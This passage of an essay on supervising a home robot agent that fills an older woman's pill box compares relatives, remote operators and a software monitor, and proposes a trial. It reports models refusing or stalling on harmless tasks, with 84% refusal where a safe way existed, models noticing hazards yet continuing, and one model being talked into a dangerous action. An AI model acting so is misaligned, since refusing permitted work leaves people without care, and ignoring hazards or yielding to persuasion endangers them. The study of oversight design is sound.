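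A relative can check the agent's work. If the agent sends the proposed medicine list to her daughter, the daughter may have the doctor's letter and spot the old drug at once, or she may be in a meeting and tap "yes". After 50 harmless requests, she has little reason to read the next one closely. She will do better if the agent sends photographs of both labels and asks about the one doubtful item than if it asks her to approve "seven medicines sorted".

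The 60 hours may also be an underestimate. Zubatiy and colleagues found that care partners of people with cognitive impairment tended to take over operating the older voice assistants because teaching the commands was harder. The mother also loses some privacy. She may not want her daughter to know that she takes an antidepressant, and the agent can't easily show the whole pill box while hiding one pill.

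**A paid remote operator** steers the arm, reads the labels through the camera and fills the pill box neatly, but puts both blood thinners in it. He is skilled at controlling the robot but knows nothing about pharmacy. He is doing the job himself, so nobody is supervising him unless someone reviews the recording.

The Robot Report says NEO can blur people's faces and stay out of rooms its owner has marked as forbidden. These protections are sensible for folding laundry but do much less here, because the operator has to read her name and the names of her drugs on the labels, and he can't do the job if the cupboard is in a forbidden bathroom.

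The robot's price also limits how much human supervision a company can provide. According to Particle.news, NEO rents for $499 a month. At $30 an hour, that would pay for 33 minutes of an operator's time a day, with nothing left over for the robot. At that rate, watching one home around the clock would cost more than $260,000 a year. Companies can therefore afford operators to teach the robot and get it out of trouble, but hardly to supervise it constantly.

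**Software that refers doubtful cases.** A second program checks each action before the arm moves. Alt proposes this kind of monitor because the models often detect a hazard and continue anyway. If the program only compares the boxes with the pharmacy's list, it will approve the old drug, which is still on the list. If it also has a rule against taking two blood thinners at once, it will stop the robot and refer the case to a pharmacist, who can phone the doctor. This is the best of the four outcomes for this request, but it depends on someone having thought of the rule in advance.

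The checker is most useful when it isn't prone to the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent fills one pill box in 100 wrongly and the checker misses 5% of those errors, one box in 2,000 reaches the woman with a mistake in it. But if half the agent's errors come from an out-of-date list that the checker also uses, the checker will miss all of those, and about one box in 190 will reach her with a mistake. Giving the checker a second source, such as the doctor's own record, would help more than a more capable model, but it would also give another company access to her medical history. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends processing data on the device where possible, which would reduce that privacy risk but not remove it.

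### Whether better agents need less supervision

Many engineers would object that these problems are temporary. Nakao and Takemoto found that newer models broke the rules less often, as did larger models among those with downloadable weights. In Alt's tests, the three most advanced models were no more dangerous with a robot arm than in chat. People make mistakes with medicines too, and a tired relative may already be worse at filling a pill box than a good agent. If agents keep improving, a human supervisor could end up mostly adding delay and sometimes overruling a correct decision.

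People shouldn't have to approve every glass of water an agent brings, but a more reliable agent can still make more mistakes in total because people give it more to do. An agent that does two tasks a day and gets one in 200 wrong makes about four mistakes a year. One that is ten times as reliable and does 40 tasks a day makes about seven. Its mistakes may also be worse, because people are more willing to trust a reliable agent with things like the password to a bank account. People who rarely see mistakes also get out of the habit of looking for them.

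The safest models in Alt's tests also created extra work, because they often stopped when they could have continued safely. In step-by-step tests where there was a safe way to do the job, the two GPT-6 models still refused or stopped to ask in 84% of cases. GPT-6 Astra left 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, although faults in the simulation caused some of these failures. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way more often than the GPT-6 models, in 53% of cases, but an operator could talk it into the dangerous one. Nakao and Takemoto saw a similar trade-off within the Claude and Gemini families, where versions that violated medical ethics less often refused more harmless commands. Stopping to ask is the right choice only if somebody answers, and if the woman with the medicines is unable to, her pills may stay in the cupboard.

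Some mistakes come from missing information rather than a lack of ability. If the doctor changed the prescription by telephone this morning and nobody recorded it, no model can work that out from the boxes. A visiting nurse might learn of it because the woman mentions the call.

Better agents should therefore change supervisors' work more than they eliminate it. Supervisors will have less and less reason to watch each movement, but the need to check the few actions that are hard to undo, and to answer when the agent is stuck, will last longer.

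### A trial to choose between them

Nobody seems to have compared the four arrangements in real homes. A trial could compare them on filling a pill box, because a pharmacist can say definitely whether the box is filled correctly.

Any agent in the trial should first pass tests in simulation. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) provides 91 hazardous household scenes based on housing and product-safety standards and on home-insurance surveys. Testing on these scenes would screen out models that make dangerous mistakes, such as putting knives in toy boxes, but it can't show how a busy relative will handle approval requests after receiving a hundred of them.

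Researchers could then recruit 800 older people who live alone and want such an agent, and assign 200 at random to each kind of supervisor. All would have the same agent and robot. People with more than mild dementia shouldn't supervise the agent themselves, so researchers would need to assign them among the other three groups and analyse them separately. A further group should have a pharmacy pack their pills each week, with no robot involved. This would be an inexpensive way to compare the robot with people doing the same job, a comparison that Qiu and colleagues complain is often missing from studies of care robots.

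Each week, a pharmacist would check every pill box after the supervisor approves it and before its owner takes any pills. Each group would produce 5,200 boxes over six months. If errors got through in 2% of boxes under one arrangement and 1% under another, there would be about 104 bad boxes versus 52, enough to tell the two apart even if the errors were moderately concentrated in certain homes. The pharmacist's check would protect participants, but supervisors shouldn't hear about the errors the pharmacist finds until the study ends, unless someone is in danger, because they would learn from feedback that ordinary households don't get.

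Real conflicts between drugs are uncommon, so researchers should also plant some. With the owner's consent, a visitor could add a box of dummy tablets to the cupboard once a month. That would give 1,200 tests per group, enough to estimate the share of planted conflicts each kind of supervisor catches, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin would be somewhat larger if the same people kept missing them.

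The trial should record everybody's time, including the daughter's, and how many requests the agent left undone. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends counting false alarms per day and the time a system takes to recover from a fault, which would show how often the robot is waiting for someone. Researchers should also record which cameras and accounts people disconnect, because an arrangement that works only while a stranger can see the bathroom cabinet isn't much use if most owners soon cut off his access.

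*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) plans to compare how well care providers think a robot will perform with how well it does. The same comparison would be worth making for every supervisor in the first and sixth months. If relatives catch most of the dummy boxes in the first month but few in the sixth, while their confidence in the agent rises, families shouldn't rely on a relative's approval for medicines. If the software and its pharmacist catch as many as the paid operators, agencies could save most of the $11,000 by using the operators only to free a stuck arm.
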